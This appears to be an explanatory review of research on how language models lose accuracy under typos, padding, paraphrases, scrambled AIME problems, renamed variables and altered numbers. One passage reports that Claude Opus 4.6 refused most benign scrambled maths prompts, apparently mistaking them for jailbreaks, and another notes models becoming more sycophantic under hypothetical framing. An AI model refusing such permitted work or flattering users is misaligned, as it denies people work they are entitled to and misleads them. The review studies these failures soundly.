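The table shows how many points of average accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
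| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level damage lowered every model's score by a similar amount, and being larger helped little. GPT-5 lost most to typos, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and 6.5 to runs of extra spaces. The differences within this column are not reliable. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point loss was 4.1 to 17.2.

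Padding separates the models more clearly, lowering accuracy by less than 2 points for the two commercial models and by 5 to 22 points for the open ones. The largest loss came from adding quotation marks at both ends of the prompt, which cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same change cut it from 33.1% to 10.7%. That last score is far below what guessing would produce, so the model is probably failing to give a readable answer letter rather than reasoning to the wrong option.

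Something similar happened when the researchers tested two of the open models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged text into their programs, writing variable names such as "numbe r", so the programs would not run. This is a failure for the user, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could work out the solution.

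A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking most, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 when the prompt had no worked examples. Spaces around punctuation barely changed it (0.91). The 63% may include chance swaps between nearly equal models, so it is stronger evidence against trusting small leaderboard gaps than large ones.

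By the brittleness score, prompt changes account for about half the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The share is above half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in question difficulty account for more of the variance on the other four benchmarks. Stronger perturbations would raise all of these scores, so they are useful for comparing models within *Brittlebench* but don't measure a fixed property of any model.

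Real prompts often have several flaws at once, so the researchers applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3-8B on them. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and some lowered it by up to about 45%. The order also mattered, because adding typos and then splitting words produces a different text from doing the reverse. These results come from one small model on one benchmark. In a separate test on two larger open models, adding more typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily, while adding more spaces or line breaks often made little difference.

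### Why typos do more harm than extra words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, looked for the cause of this sensitivity to spelling. They altered prompts in three ways. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, a character swap exchanges two adjacent letters, and filler adds phrases such as "um" or "you know". They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and repeated the test with three random seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the most sensitive benchmark, when the changes affected 10% of the words.

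| Model | Original | Keyboard noise | Character swaps | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

Filler made almost no difference, although it lengthens the prompt. With 30% of words affected, average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 19.1% under keyboard noise and 11.2% under swaps. The models also lost accuracy on the other three benchmarks, which test reading comprehension and common sense. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, lost about 17 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

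Typos also lowered the scores of a larger model and a reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points on GSM8K with character swaps, but only 1 with keyboard noise. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort lost an average of 14.7 points with keyboard noise across the four benchmarks. Both models were tested on only 100 questions per benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to how models process misspelled words. A common word such as "trays" may be a single token, while the misspelling "trasy" may break into several unfamiliar pieces. A model's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation of the others. The pieces of misspelled words received a disproportionate share of this attention, an effect the paper calls attention diversion.

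The researchers also tested whether the word pieces themselves matter more than the attention they attract. They ran each damaged GSM8K prompt again, replacing the model's attention pattern, its representations of the damaged words, or both with those from the clean prompt. Restoring only the attention made accuracy significantly worse in three of the four models, because the model was attending to the right places but the words there were still damaged. Restoring only the words helped significantly in one model. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models and had no clear effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Each result is based on 100 problems.

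Other results suggest that the amount of attention a typo diverts does not determine how much harm it does. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, yet lost several times as much accuracy. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the researchers damaged the relevant part of a maths problem, but by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, when they damaged an irrelevant sentence of equal length. A damaged word in a long passage can often be recovered from the text around it, but a quantity in a maths problem usually appears only once.

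Some of the perturbations also alter numbers, which can change the correct answer. Suppose a swap turns the baker's 12 rolls per tray into 21. The correct answer is now 4 × 21 − 30 = 54, but answers are still scored against 18, so a model that calculates perfectly is marked wrong. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved in their original form, 77% of answers became wrong when a character swap damaged a number, against 33% when it did not. Part of the loss on GSM8K therefore comes from changed problems rather than from sensitivity to spelling, but this can't explain all of it, since some answers also became wrong when the numbers were intact.

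The size of the effect is also uncertain because a separate experiment with 500 GSM8K problems found much smaller drops. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.4% to 64.2% with keyboard noise and to 68.2% with swaps, whereas the same 10% rate had lowered its score by 18 and 28 points in the main experiment. The smaller experiment was meant to rule out prompt length as the cause by comparing damaged prompts with clean ones padded to the same number of tokens. The model scored 66.2% on the padded prompts, higher than with keyboard noise but lower than with swaps. The stronger evidence against length is that filler did no harm in the main experiment, and that broken-up words predicted failures across 4,160 cases even after correcting for length.

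Automatically correcting errors in the prompt was unreliable. On BoolQ, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard noise, but reduced accuracy further when the errors were swaps. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the BoolQ prompts before answering, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it changed passages that the questions depended on. Supplying the exact original tokens fully restored accuracy, but that requires the clean text.

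### Why paraphrases did so little harm

When the prompts in *Brittlebench* contained no worked examples, no model except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points to any kind of paraphrase, and Llama 3.1 8B gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points. With worked examples, some open models lost more. Qwen3-8B lost between 2.8 and 3.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B lost between 3.3 and 4.3. Even these losses are small compared with those from typos or quotation marks. One explanation is that models really are fairly robust to rewording. They learn from text in which people express the same idea in many ways, and a fluent paraphrase uses ordinary words that the tokenizer does not split into unusual pieces.

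The paper also offers a less flattering explanation. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, and a language model tends to standardise what it rewrites. An awkward exam question may become clearer, or take on a style that other models find easier to process, which could offset any harm from the new wording. About 98% of human ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5, but a good paraphrase can still be easier than the original, so the ratings don't rule this out. *Brittlebench* cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues that found consistent losses with paraphrases written by people. However, that study reworded the instructions rather than the questions, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

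GPT-5 fits neither explanation well. It lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on all three kinds of paraphrase, even though the paraphrases came from another OpenAI model. It also lost about 4 points when the prompt had an added persona, an emotional appeal, split words, merged words or spaces around punctuation. A nearly constant loss across such different changes suggests a common cause. GPT-5 may have been unusually familiar with the original form of the prompts, or it may have scored unusually high by chance in its single run on them. Repeated runs of the original prompts would help distinguish these two possibilities.

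### New stories for old maths problems

Teachers often reuse a problem by giving it a new story. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) does the same with 130 competition-style problems at high-school level, half of them from the MATH benchmark. In one original problem, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs and may gain or lose dogs in groups of x. In the new version, two book collectors have 16 and 12 books and trade them in groups of y. The numbers, the method and the answer stay the same. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four versions of each problem, 520 in all, and the researchers checked them by hand.

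Of the 34 models tested, 28 lost accuracy. The largest losses were in two very small reasoning models, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B (11.5 points) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (9.6 points). GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. These two models had little room to improve, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.5 points despite starting at 94.6%, so a high starting score did not guarantee stability.

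These results count against the idea that text written by a model is always easier for other models. The idea could still hold for simple paraphrases, because a new story changes more than the wording. The new versions can also be wordier. One original problem says that the sum of the logarithms of six lottery numbers is an integer. Its new version writes out all six logarithms and adds a mathematics professor with a strategy. Qwen3-4B solved the original but miscounted the possible tickets in the new version. A better test for paraphrases would have people and several models reword the same questions.

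The study includes two pairs of Microsoft models, and one model in each pair has extra training in long reasoning. Together, the pairs provide the results for the four-cell comparison, with accuracy in percent and drops and gains in percentage points.

| | Original | New story | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 48.3 | 48.6 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 81.5 | 78.5 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning gain | 33.2 | 29.8 | |
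| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.8 | 28.7 | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.0 | 63.9 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning gain | 43.2 | 35.2 | |

The reasoning models keep most of their advantage, about 90% of it in the larger pair and 81% in the smaller one. They also lose more points than their counterparts, which suggests they are more sensitive to the change, but this conclusion is much weaker. With only 130 original problems, an accuracy near 80% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, although comparing versions of the same problems makes the estimate of the drop more precise. Phi-4-mini-instruct also started with lower accuracy, so it had fewer points to lose.

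Kirtane and colleagues report that Qwen's "Thinking" models generally drop more than their counterparts, but only one of the two pairs in their results fits that pattern. The 30-billion-parameter Thinking model lost 5.1 points and its counterpart lost 1.1, while the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model lost 2.8 and its counterpart lost 5.2. They also limited the open models to about 14,000 tokens of output. If a new story led a reasoning model to write a longer chain of reasoning, the limit could have cut it off before it reached an answer, and the result would look like a failure to understand the new wording.

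The researchers' choice of variation may also exaggerate the losses. They first tried four kinds on a single problem and kept the one on which the top models did worst. The choice is defensible because that variation was also the most thorough rewrite, combining a new story with new variable names, but the result applies to a fairly demanding kind of rewording.

In their preliminary tests, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% on GSM8K, whereas the larger Qwen3-32B scored only 65.1% on the original GSM8K prompts in *Brittlebench*, and 20.5% after padding. The gap between 94.7% and 65.1% is so large that it probably comes from the instructions or from how the software extracts the answer. The fall to 20.5% may therefore reflect a fragile test set-up as much as fragile reasoning.

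### New names for the variables

Renaming a variable doesn't change the underlying math problem. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) used four kinds of names to replace the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult annual contest for university students. In a problem about the volume of a cone, the radius r and the height h became the following.

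| Kind of name | r | h |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | depthvalue |
| Meaningless | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

Substituting names is one of the safest ways to change a prompt without changing its meaning, because a program makes the substitutions and rejects any names that clash. Eighteen models each answered every version once. With descriptive names, accuracy was about the same as on the originals. The other names lowered accuracy slightly, and the median drop was only 2.1 points even for the strongest of the four kinds.

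The results for individual problems look very different. After a renaming, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form. Both figures can be true if about as many problems went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

However, the 40% includes sampling noise as well as any harm done by renaming, because each version was attempted only once. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each problem regardless of the names, then on a second attempt it would fail 40% of the problems it had solved on the first, even with an identical prompt. Hao and colleagues could have measured this noise by running the original problems twice. Since they didn't, the small drop in accuracy is more dependable than the 40%.

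A follow-up experiment is consistent with chance playing a large role. The researchers retested four of the models on renamed problems they had failed after solving the originals. In some cases they also supplied the opening of the model's own earlier correct solution, translated into the new names. If the names alone had confused the model, this should have helped, but it did not help significantly more than asking again (p = 0.08). The opening of an expert's solution did help, although it left 55% to 60% of the failures unsolved.

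### Prompts without a correct answer

The problem may extend to alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest under pressure or tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Exploratory tests on 14 models in 2026 applied 26 variations to such prompts, from typos to changes in tone and framing. The effects differed across models and evaluations, and more capable models were not consistently more stable. On sycophancy, rewording the prompt shifted almost all models' scores more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence was less clear for honesty and for attempts at persuasion.

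These tests used only seven base prompts, with four runs of each variation, and relied on language models to judge the replies. Many scores were already near the top or bottom of the scale. The most consistent effect was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. But a hypothetical question is arguably a different request, so a different reply isn't necessarily a mistake.

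## What happens when the text of a problem is scrambled?

Scrambling makes a prompt harder to read than typos do, for instance by spelling every word backwards, but it follows an exact rule, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, without changing the numbers, logic or answers. Two of the three commercial models lost little accuracy, while some open reasoning models fell to zero accuracy on the hardest transformations.

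(A version of the paper from March 2026 used only the 2024 problems and had a fourteenth condition, in which a long run of solved maths problems came before the question. Its averages therefore differ from the ones below.)

### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

The examples below transform all or part of "A baker fills 4 trays." Interleaving also uses a second problem, which begins "Tom has 9 red pens." A slash marks a new line.

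| Group | Transformation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Double negation | A baker fills not not 4 trays. |
| | Opposites | A baker empties 4 trays. ("empties" means "fills") |
| | Wrappers | A 3(baker) fills 4 trays. ("3(baker)" means "baker") |
| Interleaving | By line | Problem A: A baker fills 4 trays. / Problem B: Tom has 9 red pens. |
| | By word | A Tom baker has fills 9 4 red trays. pens. |
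| | By character | AT obma khears |
| Reversal | Sentence order | She sells 2. A baker fills 4 trays. |
| | Word order | trays. 4 fills baker A |
| | Letters in each word | A rekab sllif 4 .syart |
| Grid | Rail fence (a zigzag across rows) | `b...r` / `.a.e.` / `..k..` |
| | Rectangle (clockwise around the edge) | `bake` / `s..r` / `llif` |
| | Horizontal snake | Rows run alternately right and left |
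| | Vertical snake | Columns run alternately down and up |

The prompt includes a plain-English explanation of the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. This tests whether the model can undo a transformation without also testing whether it can recognise one. Some prompts would also be ambiguous without the rule. For example, reversing the letters in each word turns "12 rolls" into "21 sllor", and a model that guessed only that the words were backwards might leave the number as 21. Double negation is given without a rule because none is needed. For opposites and wrappers, the definitions appear in the middle of the problem, so the model has to find them and apply them to the right words.

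Golikov and colleagues used Python scripts to confirm that they could reverse every transformation exactly. They cleaned the text first, because reversing the code for a formula can create an invisible control character that deletes part of the problem. They cleaned the unscrambled problems the same way, so the cleaning can't explain a difference between the two.

They describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule. The rules are simple, but applying one by hand to several hundred characters is laborious, and a person would make mistakes too.

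### How much accuracy the models lost

The benchmark covers eight models. These are the average accuracy drops across the 13 transformations for five of them.

| Model | Average accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The averages combine mild and severe effects. All the models did relatively well on the substitutions, but the open models did badly on reversals and grids. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, both open reasoning models, scored 0% on the rail fence and when the characters of two problems alternated. The 47% figure depends on the selection of transformations, since a benchmark with more grids and fewer substitutions would have given the same models larger average drops.

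Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-7B have nearly the same average, but for different reasons. Golikov and colleagues reviewed Claude's results and found that most of its drop came from refusals, as it declined the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safeguards) or a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes). Their explanation is plausible because people disguise forbidden requests with ciphers, but the refusals alone don't show what triggered them. One could test this by keeping the scrambled problem and varying the instructions around it, or by scrambling text that contains no request.

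A refusal is a failure for someone who wanted the answer, but as evidence about reasoning it is closer to a missing result, because the model never attempted the problem. Scoring only the prompts Claude answered would not solve this, since those may have been less heavily scrambled. The 52% therefore shows that Opus 4.6 was unreliable on this kind of input, but it is very weak evidence of how well the model can decode scrambled text. The figure may not hold for later Claude models.

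The gap between the open models and the other two commercial ones also has several possible causes, since the models differ in size, training and architecture. Golikov and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in architectural resilience, but GPT-5.4 also ran at high reasoning effort and may have been trained on more puzzles of this sort.

### Why isolated characters are hard to read

Byte-pair encoding, a common method of dividing text into tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so frequent words become single tokens. The model receives a number identifying each token and has to learn from training which letters the token contains.

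Scrambling removes the familiar words. When the letters of "A baker" and "Tom has" alternate, the result ends in "ears", which a tokenizer may treat as an ordinary word. But the "e" and "r" come from "baker", and the "a" and "s" come from "has". The model has to break the token into letters, assign each one to the right problem and rebuild the words. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, typos also broke words into unfamiliar pieces, but the undamaged words around them could help the model, whereas text interleaved by character has no undamaged words.

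The two snake grids are useful to compare because they contain the same characters. Here is "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each" in both forms, with underscores for spaces.

Horizontal snake:

```
A_baker_fi
yart_4_sll
s_with_12_
hcae_sllor
```

Vertical snake:

```
A_f_titolh
_ri4rwhrlc
bel_a___sa
aklsys12_e
```

On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. So although Gemini's average drop was only 8%, it has a serious weakness on at least one transformation.

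Golikov and colleagues attribute the vertical grid's greater difficulty to training on text that runs from left to right. However, the grids also differ in how they break up words. The horizontal one keeps "baker" and "with" intact and leaves the letters of most other words next to each other, though sometimes backwards. The vertical one splits every word longer than one letter. To read down a column, the model must also find the character at the same position in each row, which is harder when a token covers two or three positions. Putting a separator between all the characters in both grids would make their tokens more alike. If the vertical grid were still much harder, reading direction would be the better explanation.

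Tokenization can't fully explain the losses, because GPT-5.4 also processes text as tokens and lost only 3% on average. Splitting words into characters makes the task harder, but a sufficiently capable model can still do it.

### Decoding and mathematics in a single score

To answer a scrambled problem, a model has to recover the text and then do the maths. Leaving aside lucky answers, which are rare because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999,

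accuracy on scrambled problems = share decoded correctly × accuracy on the correctly decoded problems

Two models can get the same score on scrambled problems for different reasons. Suppose both score 80% on the original problems and 40% on the scrambled ones. The first decodes only half of the scrambled problems but solves 80% of those, so its trouble is with reading the text. The second decodes all of them but solves only 40%, so something about the decoding has made it worse at the mathematics.

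Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting, meaning it works only on text laid out in the usual way. The second model would support that conclusion, but the first would not, because even a good mathematician who copies a problem down wrongly will get the wrong answer.

Decoding errors alone can cause accuracy to collapse. If a model recovers each character correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, it will decode a 300-character problem without error only about 22% of the time. It can probably repair a wrong letter in an ordinary word, but a wrong digit or exponent changes the problem.

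A researcher can tell the two kinds of failure apart directly by having the model write out the recovered problem, using a program to compare it with the original, and calculating accuracy on the problems that match exactly. As a further check, the researcher could paste the recovered text into a fresh prompt. If the model then solved problems it had failed after decoding them itself, the decoding work left in its context must have interfered.

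Writing longer answers did not help the weaker models. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer on the rectangle and scored 0%, and Qwen3-30B produced 13,000 on the vertical snake and scored about 1%. Golikov and colleagues describe this as unproductive looping, although a limit on output length may have cut some answers short.

All of these results come from models that reason at length, so they fill only one row of the four-cell comparison and can't show whether reasoning makes a model more or less sensitive to scrambling. But a model that scores 0% with extended reasoning can't score lower with less, so it has no reasoning gain left on those prompts. This is true of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B on the rail fence and on text interleaved by character. For GPT-5.4 the gain probably survives, since decoding takes many steps and a model that answered at once would have little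 chance to carry them out, but Golikov and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### Solving several problems in a row

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the decoding step. They put several unaltered AIME problems into one prompt and told the model that the problems were unrelated. They scored only the last answer and compared this score with accuracy on single problems. By the time the model reaches the last problem, its context contains all its work on the earlier ones.

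GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 and all five open models (7 to 120 billion parameters) became less accurate. The text was in its normal form, so the filters suspected of causing Claude's refusals are unlikely to explain its drop in accuracy here.

Golikov and colleagues scored the answers in ways that tend to shrink the measured decline, so the scoring can't have created it. If a model ran out of tokens during a series, they counted the answer as correct, because the model might still have been working on the last problem. If it ran out on a single problem, they counted a failure. They also accepted the right answer anywhere in the output, in case the model had changed the order. But each AIME year supplies only 30 problems, and repeated attempts don't make up for that. The high cost of the commercial models also restricted their tests to single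 problems and series of four.

The experiment shows that doing other work first can lower accuracy. This is indirectly relevant to scrambled problems, because a model that has spent thousands of tokens decoding a grid also starts the maths with a lot of earlier work in its context. But the experiment involved no decoding, so it does not show how much of the loss on scrambled problems came from decoding errors.

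Two other papers also put several questions in one prompt. *REST* (2025) uses up to five AIME problems, or up to twelve of the easier ones from GSM8K, and instructs the model to answer them one by one. *DialogueReason* (2025) collected 16 responses to each combined prompt and found that accuracy fell as the number of questions rose, on both competition maths and graduate-level science.

The same study suggests a simple reason for the decline. Total reasoning generally grew as questions were added, but reasoning per question may have shrunk. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens on a single problem and 24,000 on a series of four. It then averages 6,000 tokens per problem, and it may do worse on the last one because it cut its work short. Scoring truncated answers generously doesn't rule this out, since a model can stop early without reaching any limit. To test this explanation, Golikov and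 colleagues would need to compare the tokens spent on the last problem with those spent on the same problem when it is posed alone.

Putting several questions in one prompt does not always make a model worse. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), two models used significantly fewer reasoning tokens when questions shared a prompt, and their accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The set-up differed in important ways: the prompt let the models reason about all the questions together and reminded them to answer "cheaply and efficiently", the tasks included extracting information from text, and the score covered every question in the batch. Shorter reasoning may remove needless second-guessing on such tasks, but it may remove a necessary step on an AIME problem.

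### Does attention to earlier problems cause the errors?

Golikov and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call intra-query attention dilution. In each of a model's attention heads, the attention weights add up to 1 for each token the model writes, so any weight on an earlier problem is unavailable for the current one.

They divided the context into the system prompt (general instructions at the start), the earlier problems and the target problem. While the model wrote its solution to the target, they measured, for each layer,

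share of attention on a region = average of the summed weights on that region's tokens

where the average runs over samples, generated tokens and heads. The first layers focused on the target problem. Middle and late layers kept between 10% and 16.5% of their attention on the earlier problems, and deeper layers placed up to 32.9% on the system prompt. Golikov and colleagues read the 10% to 16.5% as a failure to isolate the current problem, and they regard this as a structural limitation of standard attention.

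Whether 16.5% is a lot depends on how much of the context the earlier problems occupy. If a model has solved three problems and is finishing a fourth of equal length, evenly spread attention would put about 75% of its weight on the first three. By that standard, a 16.5% share means the model mostly ignores its earlier work.

An attention weight also doesn't measure how much a token affects the result. Each token has a value vector, a list of numbers carrying the information that the head passes on, and the head adds these vectors up in proportion to the weights:

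output of a head = sum over earlier tokens of (attention weight × value vector)

Suppose 15% of the attention weight falls on old tokens whose value vectors have length 0.1, and 50% falls on current tokens whose vectors have length 1. The old tokens then contribute at most 0.015 to the output, while the current ones contribute up to 0.5. The system prompt attracts up to twice as much attention as the earlier problems, yet it contains only routine instructions, and the models solve single problems well with it in place. Golikov and colleagues describe it as an attention sink, meaning that it absorbs weight that serves no particular purpose. Some of the weight on earlier problems could be equally harmless.

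Even if the earlier text does influence the model, the average share of attention it receives can't show that it causes mistakes, because the average pools correct and incorrect solutions. A clearly higher share in incorrect solutions to the same problems would give the hypothesis some support, although a model that has already gone wrong might attend more to the earlier text as a result. The data also can't show whether the models that held up, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attend less to earlier problems, which would be the most informative comparison. Outsiders can't inspect those models' weights, and hardware limits kept Golikov and colleagues from extracting attention from the two largest open models.

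Researchers could test whether attention to the earlier problems causes errors by blocking it while the model solves the last one. As a control, they could block attention to an equal amount of harmless text. If accuracy recovered only when they blocked the earlier problems, access to that text would be causing errors. They could also replace the earlier solutions with unrelated prose of the same length to test whether mathematical content does more harm than length alone. Golikov and colleagues report no test of this kind. Such tests matter because, in the typo experiments by Zhu and colleagues, restoring only the normal attention pattern made most models less accurate.

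Their proposed remedy is to let a model summarise its progress, clear its working notes and continue with a fresh context. They leave the best size for a step as an open question, because splitting the work too finely would waste computation and might discard something the model needs later. They cite leaked instructions from AntiGravity, a Google tool for AI agents, as a sign that companies already use such resets. The instructions refer to a tool for marking task boundaries, which is thin evidence about attention because a developer might want them simply to keep a long job organised. Resets could also help if the real problem is that models cut their later reasoning short, since each problem would get a fresh start. If resets raise accuracy, that will be a good reason to use them, but it won't show that diluted attention caused the errors.

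## Do the gains carry over to new versions of a problem?

A problem variant is a related question with different numbers, conditions or structure. Unlike typos, paraphrases and scrambled text, which are meant to preserve the correct answer, a variant often has a new answer, so a model can't succeed by remembering the old one. Several generations of models have lost accuracy on variants, although part of the measured loss may come from how researchers select and score the problems. In a fact-checking study that ran the same models with and without reasoning, reasoning usually still helped after the numbers changed.

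### How a template makes new versions

A template is a question with slots in place of its numbers, plus a formula for the answer. For the baker problem it could be:

A baker fills t trays with r rolls each and sells s rolls. How many rolls are left?

answer = t × r − s

A program fills the template's slots with random values and calculates the correct answer each time. The values need constraints so that, for example, a baker with 48 rolls doesn't sell 60. One template yields thousands of versions, so researchers can measure how much a model's score varies from one set of numbers to the next, and can generate new questions if the old ones leak into training data.

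A model that solves the original but fails a new version may have failed for at least three reasons.

| New version | Correct answer | Possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trays of 14 rolls, 25 sold. How many rolls are left? | 45 | The model memorised the old answer |
| 47 trays of 386 rolls, 9,758 sold. How many rolls are left? | 8,384 | The arithmetic is harder |
| 4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold, and the baker empties each tray before starting the next. How many trays still hold rolls? | 2 | The old method no longer applies |

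Wrong answers can suggest why a model failed. If it answers 18 to the version with 5 trays, it has probably recalled the original answer. If it gets the version with 47 trays wrong, its written steps show whether it set up the right sum but miscalculated. If it answers 18 when asked how many trays still hold rolls, it has probably done the familiar calculation instead of the one the new question requires. The template can't produce this last version because the answer follows a different formula, so someone has to write it.

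Two projects from 2024 made the approach popular. Srivastava and colleagues rewrote part of the MATH benchmark as programs that generate questions, which they called functional benchmarks. Leading models of the time were 58% to 80% less accurate, in relative terms, on the generated questions than on the fixed ones, though the researchers expected better prompting to narrow the gap. Every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested on GSM-Symbolic lost accuracy when only the numbers changed.

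Huang and colleagues tested new numbers separately from new methods in MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark based on 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. They wrote a simple version of each problem, which the original method could still solve, and a hard version, which needed a different method. On the hard versions, the early reasoning models o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 16.5 and 12.9 points respectively. The researchers were concerned that models had memorised techniques as well as answers, and applied those techniques without checking whether they fitted the new problem.

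Lower scores on the hard versions don't prove that the models rely on familiarity with the original problems, since a problem that needs a new method may also be harder for someone who has never seen the original. To check, researchers could give the old and new problems to separate groups of students who know neither. If the students found the two sets equally difficult, familiarity would be the more likely cause of the models' lower scores.

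### New numbers without harder arithmetic

Writing templates by hand is slow, and random values can make the arithmetic much harder. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to avoid both problems. (Their "attacks" are ordinary word problems with new numbers, and have nothing to do with safeguards.) Their software works in five steps:

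1. It turns a word problem and its answer into a symbolic calculation.
2. It works out which numbers can change and within what limits.
3. It picks new values, avoiding large numbers.
4. A language model plans the edits to the text, and a program applies them.
5. The software recalculates the answer from the symbolic version.

Checks follow each stage, and a final audit keeps only the examples that look most reliable. The sequence of operations stays the same and the numbers stay small, so failures should not be due to a new method or difficult arithmetic.

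The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters), Gemma4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12.2 to 25.8 points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose word problems are shorter and more regular, most results stayed near or above 98%.

The GSM8K drops are large for such mild changes, but the study counts only problems that a model first answered correctly. As with the renamed Putnam problems, a model would fail some of these on a second attempt even if nothing had changed, and the study leaves out problems that would have gone from wrong to right.

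Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 94.7% on GSM8K in Kirtane and colleagues' preliminary tests. At that accuracy, the selection would create a drop of only about 5 points.

Mistakes by the software could also contribute. If one new problem in ten had a wrong recorded answer or no longer made sense, a perfect model would lose 10 points. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, which gives the software more chances to misread the calculation than short problems do. Barker and colleagues attribute the difference between GSM8K and the other two datasets to the structure of the problems, but these mistakes would produce the same pattern. A person could largely settle which explanation is right by solving a sample of the new problems that the models failed.

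The study compares old problems with new ones, so it measures the loss of accuracy without showing what reasoning contributed to either score.

### Changed numbers with reasoning on and off

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested three models with and without reasoning on a different kind of problem, in which the model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim is true or false. The researchers took claims that fact-checkers had already labelled and changed the numbers in them.

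Three of the changes have a true and a false version. One replaces a number with a range. If the evidence gives a figure of 25%, the changed claim might say "between 20 and 30 percent", which is true, or "between 30 and 40 percent", which is false. The other two round numbers and write digits out as words, either correctly or incorrectly.

The two forms should be considered together because a model can score well on either one by favouring a particular reply. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 93.1% of the false ranges but accepted only 43.9% of the true ones. The table below averages accuracy over the two forms, which removes most of the benefit of favouring one reply. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without reasoning, then with it, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

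| Model | Digits to words | Rounded number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 → 81.6 | 75.9 → 84.4 | 71.3 → 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 69.5 → 77.0 | 82.4 → 83.3 | 74.7 → 83.1 |
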